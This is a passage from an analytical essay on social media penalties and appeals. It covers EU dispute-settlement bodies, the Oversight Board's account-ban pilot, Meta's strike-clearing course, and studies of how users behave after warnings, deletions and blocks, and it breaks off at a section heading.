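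*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, breaks down the 84.4% figure. In cases where User Rights did a substantive legal review, the rate was 72.1%. In disputes over restricted content where User Rights expected the platform to send the content, it decided 66% on the basis of missing information, nearly all of them for the user. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their three co-authors work for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and advice. They have an interest in the system's success, but most of the evidence against the 84.4% figure comes from them.

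Outside bodies examined more than 1,800 disputes in the first half of 2025 and overturned 52% of the platforms' decisions, according to European Commission figures that Stieffatre reported for the news service Agence Europe. The rates of 52%, 59% and 72% can't be used to rank the bodies by strictness, because users choose where to apply and each body accepts different disputes. But at all three rates, users who persist and get a real review win at least half the time. Like the platforms' own appeal figures, these are not error rates.

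Before it rules, User Rights also passes the user's explanation to the platform, which can reverse its decision at once. Platforms did so in 35.8% of completed cases, though the rate was more than half at one platform and around 2% at another. Some of these reversals must be corrections of errors that the platform recognised from the user's explanation. In other cases, the platform may have decided that the dispute was not worth contesting.

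User Rights measures compliance in two ways. The first is the share of cases in which the platform ends up handling the content as User Rights thinks it should, including cases where User Rights agreed with the platform. The second is the share of cases in which the complainant gets what they asked for.

| | Content handled as User Rights recommended | Complainant got what they wanted |
|---|---|---|
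| TikTok | Nearly 90% | 69% |
| LinkedIn | Not given separately | 53% |
| Meta's platforms | About 13% | Below 7% |
| All platforms | 64.9% | Not given |

Users who dispute a Meta decision are about a tenth as likely to succeed as users who dispute a TikTok decision.

Appeals Centre Europe has much weaker evidence on compliance, because platforms do not consistently tell it what they have done. It knows of some successes, such as an artistic nude that Meta restored to Facebook in March 2026, about three months after the photographer from Czechia applied. But the Centre knows of only a handful of cases in which platforms implemented its more than 1,000 rulings on hate speech reported by three civil society organisations. TikTok, which does very well in the User Rights figures, had still not removed a doctored news video about the war in Ukraine weeks after the Centre ruled against it.

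Meta has little reason to send the disputed post to the dispute body, because it may then lose on the merits. If it withholds the post, it gets a default ruling that reveals no mistake, and it can ignore either kind of ruling. Regulators could change this by treating repeated defaults as a failure to engage in good faith. For now, platforms, dispute bodies, regulators and the European Commission are discussing a set of best practices, and the Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA* outlines possible measures.

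The Commission has had more success with the stages before outside review. Between April 2024 and July 2025, HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested the largest platforms' reporting tools, complaint systems and handling of disputes taken to outside bodies, and found serious deficiencies. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made a set of promises by Meta legally binding. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), Meta has four months to simplify how users report illegal content and challenge its decisions. Users must be able to reach the reporting form within two clicks, down from between 11 and 20. The promises cover access to Meta's own procedures, and no comparable order requires Meta to follow outside rulings.

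### The ban that the Oversight Board upheld

Meta promises in advance to carry out the Oversight Board's decisions, so they have a force that the Article 21 bodies' decisions lack. Until 2026, however, the Board could review only individual posts. Michael McConnell, a Board member, writes that he constantly hears from people who cannot see why Meta disabled their accounts. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, he explains that the Board could do nothing for them until Meta invited it to review one account case as a pilot.

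Meta referred to the Board five posts that an Instagram user made from December 2024 to July 2025. Two showed a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. A third called her a whore and accused her, without evidence, of sexual activity with a public figure. A fourth used an anti-gay slur against politicians. The fifth showed a couple who appeared to be having oral sex on public transport, alleged that they belonged to a religious minority, and called for their deportation. The user claimed that the incident happened in his country, but the Board found that it had not happened there.

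Meta did not act on the bullseye posts when they appeared. The journalist complained to employees she knew, who got internal teams to look at the account. On the first review, Meta removed the post with the sexual insult and added a strike. It identified the threats only on the second review, then banned the user and disabled his linked accounts, two of which had also targeted her. The Oversight Board pointed out that somebody without contacts at Meta would have had no way to get help.

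The journalist told the Board that the man had a history of violence and had stalked her offline as well as on several platforms. She had taken security measures that restricted her personal and professional life. The Board had no statement from the banned user, because Meta had brought the case and he had not appealed to it, so it judged his ban on evidence from Meta and the journalist he had threatened.

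The ruling is hard to fault on that evidence. The Board held that the bullseyes were credible threats to shoot the journalist and that they encouraged the poster's followers to do the same. It has defended figurative threats in earlier cases, including an Iranian protest slogan and remarks about Japan's prime minister, but it found no sign that these were figurative. One of the two posts compared politicians to autocrats, which is political opinion, but the threat to the journalist was unrelated to that comparison. The kidnapping joke would very likely not count as a credible threat under this test, since anyone who knew about the dinner would see that the writer threatened nobody.

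The Board then found that the man was not a political leader whom the public had an interest in hearing, and that his large following made the threats more dangerous. It treated his failure to respond to earlier restrictions as relevant but not decisive. It concluded that a permanent ban was the least intrusive way to keep the journalist safe.

It also blamed Meta's slowness for leaving the journalist exposed to the threats for a long time and for giving the user fewer chances to understand what he had done wrong and stop. Meta found several of his violations only during the late review, when the next penalty was already a permanent ban. Escalating penalties can teach users the rules only if each strike arrives soon after the violation.

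### No penalty between a strike and a permanent ban

The Board's main objection to Meta's penalties was that Meta has no penalty for a grave violation between a permanent ban and the ordinary strike system. A reviewer who thinks a user has made a serious threat but sees mitigating facts has to choose between a penalty that is too harsh and one that may be far too mild.

The Board comes closest to recommending forgiveness when it suggests a long, fixed-term suspension for cases with mitigating facts, which it did not find here. Meta already has such a suspension for public figures during civil unrest. A suspension could protect the threatened person for a time while leaving open the possibility that the user will change.

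A suspension protects the target only while it lasts. If the man had returned after a year and still wished the journalist harm, Meta's leniency would have put her at risk. The Board does not say how Meta should decide whether such a person is safe to readmit, or whether it should consult the target.

On Instagram, the penalties for ordinary violations jump from a block on live video to a ban. For these violations, the Board proposes putting an account in read-only mode for a set period, so that the user could see friends' posts but not publish. This fits the offence better, since a block on live video does nothing to someone who breaks the rules in ordinary posts. McConnell adds that users cannot easily tell an "egregious" violation, which can end an account at once, from a "severe" one, which brings a heavier kind of strike.

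The Board was also uneasy about how Meta's reviewers decide that a violation is egregious. Meta told the Board that they work case by case and weigh factors such as "user behavior and recent activity". The Board called these factors extremely broad and warned that the outcome could depend on which reviewer got the case. It acknowledged that detailed instructions also carry a risk, because reviewers who follow a long checklist may reason mechanically and miss a threat that the checklist did not anticipate.

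Philosophers and lawyers have argued over the same choice between fixed rules and individual judgement in criminal sentencing. The Board calls for a more detailed framework, at least partly public, that still leaves reviewers room to consider context. That is sensible, but the Board did not draft the framework, so it left open how much room reviewers should have. It suspects the lack of guidance may explain why Meta repeatedly missed the threats, but the facts fit another explanation equally well, that nobody with authority looked at the posts until the journalist found someone to ask.

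### What the Board thinks an appeal requires

Because the case was a pilot, the Oversight Board made no formal recommendations. It set out principles for all social media companies, several of which concern appeals:

- Users should be able to explain in writing why the decision was wrong, with access to the company's reasons and to any exceptions that might apply.
- Companies should explore tags such as "it's satire" or "it's news reporting", which users could attach to an appeal.
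- An appeal is not effective if the company runs the same decision through the same automated process.
- Companies should give priority to human review in edge cases, which matters most for single-violation bans.
- Banned users should still be able to see the reasons for the ban and the status of their appeal.

One objection to rerunning the same process on appeal is that a second review helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier wrongly bans 100 people and all of them appeal. If the same program reviews the same posts, it will give nearly the same answers and restore almost no accounts. A different program that repeats 70% of the original mistakes would restore 30 accounts. A reviewer who makes unrelated mistakes and recognises four in five wrongful bans would restore 80.

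New information can have the same effect as a new reviewer. The joker's post contains no clue that the kidnapping is a dinner, so a careful human who sees only the post may agree with the classifier. A satire tag and one sentence of explanation would give either of them the missing context. Guilty users can write such explanations too, so the reviewer still has to judge whether each one is believable.

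The Board wants companies to use advances in AI for more accurate reviews that take account of what users write, but it does not insist that a person decide every appeal. Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users can often appeal a wrongful ban only through more AI. Both could be true if software handles the early stages and many users never reach the last one, but Meta has not published figures that would show whether this happens.

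Meta's cross-check programme has a person review decisions about certain important accounts before the company acts. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) asked why the programme had not covered accounts belonging to No Kings, an American protest movement, after Meta mistakenly acted against one of them before the midterm elections. It also criticised Meta for wrongly restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, under its fraud rules. Errors against well-known accounts at least attract a public statement from the Board, while an ordinary user with the same complaint has to rely on the appeal.

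In its principles, the Board wants companies to publish the number of strikes that leads to a permanent ban, as YouTube already does. It also wants them to report how many accounts they disable for a single violation, and under which rule, and how many they disable through strikes, with breakdowns by region and language. Its list of statistics does not include appeals, reversals or errors, so the public could not tell how many bans were mistakes even if a company published everything on the list.

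### Meta's response

Meta had promised in January 2026 to implement whatever the Oversight Board decided. Because the Board upheld the ban, Meta didn't have to change anything to keep that promise. Meta welcomed the decision and responded to the wider criticisms by saying it would review the Board's recommendations and then publish its initial responses, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. Meta does not appear to have published a fuller reply by early December. McConnell gives the company some credit for work already under way, such as its AI support assistant.

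Meta has since referred a second account case to the Oversight Board. The Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes an Instagram account that had posted nothing except a profile picture. The picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organisation of the early twentieth century, and the account's name contained a racial slur. Two users reported it, and a human reviewer found that the picture broke Meta's rules on dangerous organisations. Meta removed the picture, applied a severe strike and, in February 2026, permanently disabled the account. The user did not appeal.

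The case will test how much a reviewer can infer about someone's intentions from a picture and a name. Meta argues that a profile picture signals support for the group it shows, whereas Meta would only have removed the same image from an ordinary post. The Board has asked for public comments on the role of context and discretion in such decisions.

Meta selected both account cases, and in both it had strong grounds for saying the user broke its rules. The Board still has no mandate to take account cases brought by banned users. People who say Meta banned them for child exploitation material they never posted can therefore comment on other people's cases but cannot have the Board review their own bans. The Board expects to issue formal recommendations in future account cases and has said it hopes to engage with users and victims of abuse as it does so.

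## What users do after a warning, a suspension or a cleared record

Evidence from Quebec's drivers and New York's arrest records applies only indirectly to people who break rules online. Meta has published a few figures on how its users behave after a strike, and researchers have followed users of Facebook, Twitter, Wikipedia and Reddit after deletions, warnings and temporary blocks. Most of the people the researchers followed were not caught again within a few weeks, but it is hard to tell whether the penalty, the leniency or neither was the reason.

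### Meta's figure of nearly 80%

When Meta softened Facebook's penalty ladder in February 2023, Bickert reported that nearly 80% of users with a low number of strikes did not break the rules again in the next 60 days. She took this to mean that most people respond well to a warning and an explanation. A participant in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) similarly claimed that many users who break a rule do so once and stop after some education.

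That may well be true, but the 80% doesn't establish it, because Bickert gave no comparison group. Suppose warnings do nothing at all, and users with a few strikes keep getting caught at random, 1.36 times a year on average. The chance that one of them gets through 60 days without another strike is:

e^(−1.36 × 60 ÷ 365) ≈ 0.80

Meta would have found the same 80%, although only about a quarter of these users would go a whole year without offending. This shows only that Meta might see that figure even if its warnings had no effect. It is not an estimate of how often real users offend, because they differ from one another.

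The 80% also includes people who stopped posting, moved to a new account or committed later violations that Meta missed. Bickert cited the figure as a reason for the change, so it describes users under the older, harsher system and can't be used to measure the effects of the milder one.

Bickert added that Meta's analysis supported delaying severe penalties until the seventh strike, but she published no numbers to back this up. She also pointed out that 30-day blocks had made persistent offenders harder to spot and sometimes kept them on the site longer. Blocked users can't post, so they collect no strikes and look well behaved in any study that counts violations.

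### Clearing a warning with a course

The Oversight Board had recommended letting users who post someone's private information edit it out. Meta built something broader, a short course that clears a first warning. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025) covers 12 January to 10 April 2025. Eligible users who opened the notice about their violation could either appeal or take the course to remove the warning.

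| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the notice | Over 7.1 million | Over 730,000 |
| Started the course | Over 2.6 million (37%) | Over 340,000 (47%) |
| Finished it and lost the strike | Over 2.1 million (30%) | Over 290,000 (40%) |
| Survey answer: "I didn't know the rule" | Nearly 50% | Over 44% |
| Survey answer: "You misunderstood my post" | Over 35% | Over 36% |

The percentages in the first three rows are shares of users who opened the notice. Meta does not report how many never opened it.

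Meta writes that the course helps users avoid future violations, but its figures only measure take-up, not how many people broke a rule again afterwards. A low reoffending rate among those who finished would be hard to interpret, because they chose to take the course. Suppose careful users reoffend 10% of the time and careless users 30%, with or without the course. If only the careful ones take it, the course will appear to cut reoffending by two-thirds even though it has no effect.

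The survey answers are more revealing. More than 80% of the Facebook users who started the course filled in the survey, so the number who told Meta that it had misunderstood their post is at least:

2,600,000 × 0.80 × 0.35 ≈ 730,000

Instagram adds roughly another 100,000. These people believed Meta had made a mistake but took the course instead of appealing. The person who joked about kidnapping a friend for dinner would probably be among them. The choice is easy to understand, since the course takes a few minutes and reliably clears the strike, while an appeal may fail. But only an appeal can bring the post back. Meta's appeal statistics also leave out mistakes that users don't appeal, so the more attractive the course is, the more errors those statistics miss.

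Meta read the answers as a sign that many users had broken rules without meaning to. That fits the users who said they didn't know the rule, but those who said Meta misunderstood them were denying that they had broken one. Neither answer gives a reliable count, because both make the user look better and nobody checked them. Meta could ask reviewers to reread a few thousand of the posts that users said were misunderstood, which would show how many of the strikes it forgave were its own errors.

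The participant in *Content Moderation Futures* proposed giving users about 24 hours to undo the violation themselves and adding a strike only if they did not. This proposal is closer to the Board's original idea.

### Comments just above and just below the deletion threshold

To measure how deleting a comment affects the commenter's later conduct, researchers need to compare that person with similar people whose comments the platform did not delete. A platform can't easily create that comparison group by leaving threats online at random. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) used the way Facebook's software already worked to find such a group. Cheng was at Meta, and the data covered 412 million public English-language comments on posts by American adults from June to August 2022.

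They studied the classifier that enforces Facebook's policy on violence and incitement. Facebook hides comments that score above one threshold, so that people see them only if they change a setting. It deletes comments that score above a higher threshold and warns their authors. Authors with a recent earlier violation also could not post for 24 hours.

Suppose the deletion threshold is 0.9, as in the earlier illustration. A comment that scores 0.899 and one that scores 0.901 are almost the same, and so, on average, are the people who wrote them. If the second group then breaks fewer rules, the deletion is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. In this case it is "fuzzy", because Facebook sometimes deletes comments below the threshold after users report them and sometimes spares comments above it. The researchers correct for that with a division:

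effect of deletion = change in later violations at the threshold ÷ change in the chance of deletion at the threshold

In an invented example, users just above the deletion threshold average 0.06 fewer later violations than users just below it, and the chance of deletion is 50 percentage points higher above the threshold. The effect of a deletion is then 0.06 ÷ 0.5 = 0.12 fewer later violations per user.

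The table gives the real estimates. Each is the change, per user, in the number of later comments that Facebook hid or deleted.

| Days after the deletion | First offence: deletion and warning | Repeat offence: deletion and 24-hour suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| 14 | −0.14 | −0.16 |
| 21 | −0.20 | −0.17 (could be chance) |
| 28 | −0.19 | −0.28 |

First offenders just below the threshold had an average of 0.23 comments hidden or deleted in the first week, so deletion roughly halved violations. Users whose comments were deleted also wrote 4.6 fewer comments that week, against an average of 13. After 28 days that gap had shrunk to about two comments, which could be chance. These users went back to commenting as much as before, but they didn't commit extra violations to make up for the earlier drop.

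Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe the effect on rule-breaking as long-lasting. But their totals are cumulative, and for first offenders, 0.12 of the 0.19 reduction over 28 days came in the first week, so the later weeks added little. It isn't certain that the effect fades, because the margins of error are wide and the groups shrink as the follow-up gets longer, but the results don't show that a strike still restrains anyone after a month.

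The data in the last row don't support the conclusion that a suspension works better than a warning. The plausible range for repeat offenders, 0.08 to 0.48 fewer violations, overlaps the range for first offenders, 0.09 to 0.29. The two groups also contain different people, so even a clear gap would not have shown that the suspension caused the difference.

Part of the benefit came from people whom Facebook had not penalised. In threads with 20 or fewer comments when the software acted, deleting one comment led to about 0.9 fewer hidden or deleted comments from other users. Removing a threat can therefore prevent a quarrel even if the person who wrote it learns nothing from the removal.

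The method measures the effect only at the threshold, which is also where the classifier is least sure that a deleted comment broke the rules. Some of the users who "improved" were probably jokers who learned to avoid certain words. The same kind of software then counted their later violations, so somebody who found a wording that it misses would look reformed too. And since Facebook hid the comments just below the line, the study compares deletion with hiding, and may understate the effect of deletion compared with doing nothing. (Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on its author.)

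### Warnings that carry no penalty

Researchers can randomise warnings more easily than penalties. *Short of Suspension* (Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment run on Twitter without the company's involvement. In July 2020 the researchers collected recently created accounts that had used hateful terms, downloaded lists of their followers and waited for Twitter to suspend some of the accounts. That left 27 suspended accounts with 4,327 followers who had used hateful terms in at least 3% of their tweets. The researchers randomly assigned these followers to get one of six public warnings or none. The warnings said that an account they followed had been suspended and that theirs could be too.

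In the week after the warning, the hateful share of the warned users' tweets fell by 0.7 percentage points from an average of 7%, or about a tenth. The effect was gone a month later, according to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021).

The politest warnings, such as one that began "I understand that you have every right to express yourself", were followed by declines of 15% to 20%. Messages that stressed what a suspended user stands to lose had no effect distinguishable from zero. The differences between the six messages were small enough to be due to chance, but they are weak evidence that fear of losing the account was not what changed people's behaviour. The researchers suggest that the warnings may have made users pay more attention to their language.

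The researchers saw no backlash to these warnings, which came from strangers with about 100 followers. Warnings from Twitter itself might have worked better or provoked a backlash. The researchers did not recommend that Twitter adopt the scheme, partly because they did not know how often Twitter suspended people by mistake, and naming a wrongly suspended user in a public warning would add to the harm.

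An experiment in Japan, in which the platform itself sent the warnings, had longer-lasting results. Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi (2025), in *Reducing Sexual Predation and Victimization Through Warnings and Awareness among High-Risk Users*, studied Pigg Party, an app whose mostly young users chat through avatars. Takano works for the company that runs it. For 138 days in 2022, software looked for players likely to break the rules against sexual grooming or to become targets of it. About 12,800 of these players received a message saying that the way they played might get them into trouble and reminding them not to share contact details, arrange to meet or send pictures of themselves. A control group of the same size received no message.

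In the trial by Takano and colleagues, violations by women fell for 12 weeks, but the effect on men was limited. Warned players used the app on as many days as unwarned players. Likely offenders and likely victims received the same wording, because a child whom a predator has persuaded to send photos is both an offender and a victim. The players had not yet broken the rules when the software chose them, so the trial tests prevention and provides little evidence about forgiving people who have. It does suggest that warnings can have effects that last longer than the one week seen on Twitter.

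### After a temporary block on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's moderators can block an editor for a fixed time, and every block is recorded in a public log. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) uses that log to follow 6,026 editors for at least six months after their first block, with data ending in June 2018. The study excludes accounts that existed only to cause trouble. The remaining editors had been active for at least a month before moderators blocked them for personal attacks, harassment, disruptive editing or "edit warring", in which editors keep undoing each other's changes. The typical block lasted one day.

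Moderators blocked 15.4% of these editors again within a week and 38.5% within six months. They never blocked 47.7% again in the period the data cover, and the rest reoffended after more than six months. Within six months, 30% of all the editors had stopped commenting on discussion pages, a third of them during the block.

The paper's introduction gives the rate of reoffending within six months as 18%, which can't be right for the whole group. Moderators eventually blocked about 52% again, half of them within 32 days, so about 26% of the group had been blocked again by then. The 47.7% who weren't blocked again may include editors who had left and so couldn't be blocked. Depending on how many had left, the share who stayed for at least six months without being blocked again could be anywhere from 18% to 48%.

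Editors given longer blocks did not reoffend less, but they were more likely to leave. Within a month, 30% of editors blocked for more than a day had left, compared with 24% of those with shorter blocks. This suggests that longer blocks don't improve conduct, although moderators presumably give them to worse offenders, which could hide a benefit.

How editors saw the block seemed to matter more. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil studied this through what editors wrote to moderators while blocked. Those who apologised were less likely to reoffend, and those who aggressively questioned the moderators were somewhat more likely to. Editors who used words such as "unfair" or "wrongly" also seemed to reoffend more, but that link did not hold up when the researchers compared editors of similar age and activity on the site.

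Wikipedia moderators shortened the block for 15% of editors, and these editors were significantly more likely to stay out of trouble, although the median reduction was only 22 hours. Reversals on most platforms are a mix of forgiveness and corrections of mistakes, but Wikipedia's are mainly forgiveness. Its policy describes mistaken blocks as extremely rare, and in the usual successful appeal, the editor admits the offence and convincingly promises not to repeat it. The result for shortened blocks is therefore the closest any of these studies comes to showing that people behave better after a platform forgives them.

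The researchers think early release may improve editors' behavior by persuading them that the system is fair. A simpler explanation is that moderators release the editors who look least likely to reoffend. If moderators judge this well, those editors would have behaved better even without early release. The study is correlational, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations. Doing so would require moderators to grant a random half of the appeals they found hardest to decide.

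Predicting who would reform was difficult. The researchers trained a program on editors' activity and time on the site, then tested whether it could tell apart pairs in which one editor had reoffended within six months and the other had not. It was right 60.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they advised against using it in real moderation. Reviewers who decide whether a banned user may return have more information than the program had, but the result is a reason to be modest about such judgements.

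### Newer evidence from Reddit

People issue Wikipedia's blocks, and the 2019 study predates most of today's automated enforcement. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) compares removals by bots and by human moderators on Reddit, using 11.8 million removals that affected 9.3 million users between 2021 and 2025. It assigns each user a probability of withdrawing (posting far less than before), resisting (having an unusually high share of later posts removed) or complying (doing neither). Most users had no further removals.

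Users were more likely to comply and less likely to withdraw after a removal by a bot than after one by a human moderator. Withdrawal was 8.5 percentage points lower after removals by bots than after removals by the shared accounts that moderation teams use. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's decision less personally, but they did not ask users. The gap may also reflect the cases that bots handle. More than half of the bots' removals concerned accounts that were too new, unverified or short of "karma", Reddit's score for contributions, and someone who tries to post too early has done little wrong and has little to reform. The gap persisted within each category of violation, which weakens this objection, although bots and people may still handle different cases within a category.

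The average probability of complying was 76.5% after removals for harmful or illegal content, compared with 87.8% after removals for formatting mistakes. Long explanations for harmful content were associated with more repeat violations, while reasoned explanations of formatting rules were associated with fewer. Meta's view that explaining a removal helps prevent the next one may therefore hold mainly for people who want to follow the rule but don't know how. However, the messages were not assigned at random, so moderators may also have written their longest explanations to the most stubborn users.

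Averages can also hide a minority who react badly. Reddit closed about 2,000 communities at once in 2020. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) found that 15.6% of the affected users left the site and those who stayed became 4.1% less toxic on average, but about 5% of users became much more toxic. These users lost a community rather than getting a strike, so these percentages don't apply to penalty ladders.

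### Letting software choose the penalty

The studies so far all measure what happens after a given penalty. *Predictive Response Optimization*, a 2025 paper from Meta, describes a system that chooses penalties using reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and improves its choices by observing the results. For each suspicious account, the system predicts how much abuse and how much harm to legitimate use would follow from each available action, then picks the best trade-off.

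In an example with invented numbers, Meta's system predicts that disabling an account would prevent 100 units of abuse but lose five days of legitimate use, while a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that is hard for bots) would prevent 80 units and lose one day. If Meta values a day of legitimate use at 10 units, disabling the account scores 100 − 50 = 50 and the CAPTCHA scores 80 − 10 = 70, so the system shows the CAPTCHA. The real system also experiments with options it has less data on.

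Meta tested it in 2023 on accounts that its classifiers suspected of scraping, which means collecting other users' data automatically. It randomly assigned about half the accounts to the new system and half to fixed rules:

- On Instagram, with about 546,000 accounts in each group, the new system cut scraping by 59% over two weeks, and accounts were active on slightly more days. The old rules there were crude, and either disabled a suspicious account or did nothing.
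- On Facebook, with about 495,000 accounts in each group, it cut scraping by 4.5% with no significant loss of activity. The old rules were more refined and already chose between two responses.

Because it used random assignment, this study is better evidence about penalties than Meta's 80% figure. A wider choice of responses, many of them milder than disabling the account, stopped more abuse without driving legitimate users away. But the study covers bots and the people who run them. A puzzle can stop someone from scraping without teaching them to respect a rule, and someone who insults strangers may respond quite differently.

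Offenders also adapt. One test added a warning that users had to acknowledge before continuing. This cut scraping by 15%, and the system chose the warning 13% of the time. A month later, it chose the warning only 4% of the time, because some scrapers had learned to get around it. The main tests measured only two weeks, so they would have missed this change. Meta's engineers left long-term effects and repeat offenders for future work.

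The system also measures harm narrowly. It counts lost activity and bug reports, so a wrongly penalised user who completes every check without complaint barely counts. According to the paper, some legitimate "power users" behave so much like bots that the system may penalise them too often, but they are too few to affect the overall cost figures. Strike ladders have the same weakness when a company judges them by averages, because a creator whom a classifier repeatedly misclassifies is one account among billions.

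### Testing expiry itself

None of these researchers varied how long a violation stays on the record. Facebook's strikes were still in force when the 28-day follow-up ended. Wikipedia's blocks expired but stayed in the public log. Meta's course removes a strike early, but Meta published no results for users who kept their strikes. The Quebec study of expiring licence points is still the closest to a direct test.

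A platform could easily run a randomized experiment to test how clearing a record affects conduct. It would tell all users who had just received a strike for an ordinary violation that the strike would last a year. After 90 days, it would clear the strikes of a randomly chosen half and let them know. Both groups would have had the same rule and the same expectations until then, so any later difference in conduct would come from clearing the record. The users whose strikes remained would get what the platform had promised them.

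This would not measure the whole effect of a 90-day rule, because people may take a strike less seriously if they know from the start that it will expire soon. To measure the whole effect, the platform would need a second experiment in which it randomly set new strikes to expire after 90 days or one year and told users which applied to them. Comparing the two experiments would show whether short expiry changes behaviour mainly through users' expectations or through the clean record itself.

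Size would not be an obstacle. If 20% of users with a lasting strike reoffend, a platform that wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 21% needs, in each group, about:

7.84 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.21 × 0.79) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 25,600 users

If half of users reoffend, a trial needs about 39,000 users in each of two groups to detect a one-percentage-point difference in reoffending, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Meta cleared the strikes of more than 2.1 million Facebook users in three months, far more than such a trial would need.

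The platform should follow both groups for at least a year after the 90th day, counting everyone it assigned, including those who leave, and looking for new accounts they open. Reviewers who don't know which group a user is in would need to check a random sample of posts, since strike counts alone would miss violations by people who learn to evade the classifier. They should report violations both per post and in total, because a user with a clean record gets lighter penalties for the next offence and so has more time to post. The platform would also need to track reports from people targeted by returning offenders, and stop the test if those reports rose sharply.

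The reviewers should also recheck the original strikes. Clearing the records of users who never broke a rule can hardly reform them, and including them would make expiry look safer than it is for real offenders.

YouTube users know that a strike lasts 90 days, so the company could use its logs to study deterrence without running an experiment. If violations on active channels jump soon after day 90, some creators are probably waiting for the strike to expire. Otherwise, the strike was probably not deterring many of them by then.

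## What penalised users and moderators say is fair

A user who gets no further strikes may have accepted the penalty or may have stopped posting in disgust, and researchers have to ask users to find out which. Most of these researchers start from procedural justice, a theory that the Yale psychologist Tom Tyler has tested for decades on courts and police forces. Under this theory, people judge an authority by how it reaches a decision as well as by the result, and they follow its rules more willingly when the process seems fair. They judge fairness by whether they can give their side, whether the authority is consistent and respectful, and whether it seems to mean well.

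Studies of penalised users and moderators measure how fair a penalty feels, which is a poor guide to whether it was correct. Users who broke the rules may still feel wronged, and users penalised by mistake may accept the strike because the explanation was polite.

### Why Twitter's rule-breakers posted, and how Twitter treated them

In *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022) worked with Twitter to survey users who had broken its rules on hateful conduct, abuse or self-harm in the previous 30 days. Twitter showed the invitation to 186,405 accounts, and 10,487 people (5.6%) started the survey. The researchers then matched the answers to each account's violations over the following 90 days.

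When asked why they had posted the tweet, 32.8% of the penalised users said they thought it was appropriate, and 18.5% said they were defending themselves or someone else. About one in ten said they had lost their temper. Only 1.6% said they wanted to harm someone, but the true share is surely higher, since few people admit malice to the company that has just punished them. A quarter either thought Twitter had no rules about behaviour or weren't sure.

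The survey also asked users whether they agreed with seven statements about how Twitter had handled the removal. The table shows how closely each answer was related to users' overall view of the process and to their later record, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Statement | Link with overall fairness | Link with reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter treated me with respect | 0.64 | −0.09 |
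| I understand why Twitter asked me to remove the tweet | 0.61 | −0.06 |
| Twitter considers my feedback about the rules | 0.58 | −0.08 |
| Twitter considered my point of view | 0.55 | −0.04 |
| Twitter clearly explained its decision | 0.52 | −0.06 |
| Twitter treats everyone the same | 0.49 | −0.07 |
| Twitter gave me an opportunity to give my point of view | 0.42 | −0.03 |

Respect mattered most, which surprised the researchers because nobody from Twitter speaks to these users. They suggest that the silence may feel disrespectful. Believing that Twitter had considered their comments mattered more to users than having an opportunity to comment, which mattered least. A text box on an appeal form probably does little for users who doubt that anyone reads their comments.

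Perceived fairness was only weakly linked to reoffending. Twitter caught 22% of the respondents breaking a rule again within 90 days. After allowing for users' past violations, Katsaros and colleagues put the link between overall fairness and reoffending at −0.05 in one place and −0.07 in another. If half the users felt fairly treated, the first figure would mean that roughly 20% of them reoffended, against 24% of the rest, and the second would mean roughly 19% against 25%. Perceived fairness and past violations together accounted for only 3% of the variation in who reoffended.

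The process may not explain even that small gap. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a tweet is likely both to resent its removal and to post something similar. The survey also missed anyone whom Twitter had since banned, so it can't show what permanently banned users would consider fair. An earlier Facebook experiment provides better evidence of cause. After removing users' posts, Facebook sent a randomly chosen group a message stressing the fairness of its procedures, and they were less likely to break the rules again than users who got no message.

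The result was different on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours who sign up with real names and addresses. *Different Sides of Fairness* (2025), by Katsaros, Nobo and Tyler, surveyed 1,004 users who had lost posts there and 2,536 who had reported posts. According to *Psychology of Content Moderation*, a set of lecture slides about the study, users who thought the system fair visited more often afterwards but had no fewer posts removed. The estimated link between perceived fairness and removals was −0.032, with a margin of error of about 0.10, so the survey could have missed an effect like the one seen on Twitter. About a third of those who had lost posts didn't remember the removal.

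### Whether a fair process makes up for a bad result

Katsaros says in New Public's *Social media punishment does not need to be a Kafkaesque nightmare* that people care much more about how a platform decides than about whether a comment stays up. In the Twitter survey, responses to the seven statements were more strongly related to overall fairness (0.52) than agreement with the decision was (0.35). But those responses partly reflect agreement too, because a user who agrees that a tweet was abusive will also tend to say that they understand why Twitter wanted it gone.

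Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and randomly varied whether they were said to come from paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. People saw the expert panel as more legitimate than the algorithm or the jury, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it. They were judging decisions about somebody else's post, which may make it easier to focus on the outcome. Nextdoor users gave the process and the outcome about equal weight.

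A platform can't rely on courtesy to make up for wrong decisions. A user penalised for joking about kidnapping a friend for dinner might appreciate a respectful notice, but would still have a strike for a threat they never made.

### Being heard

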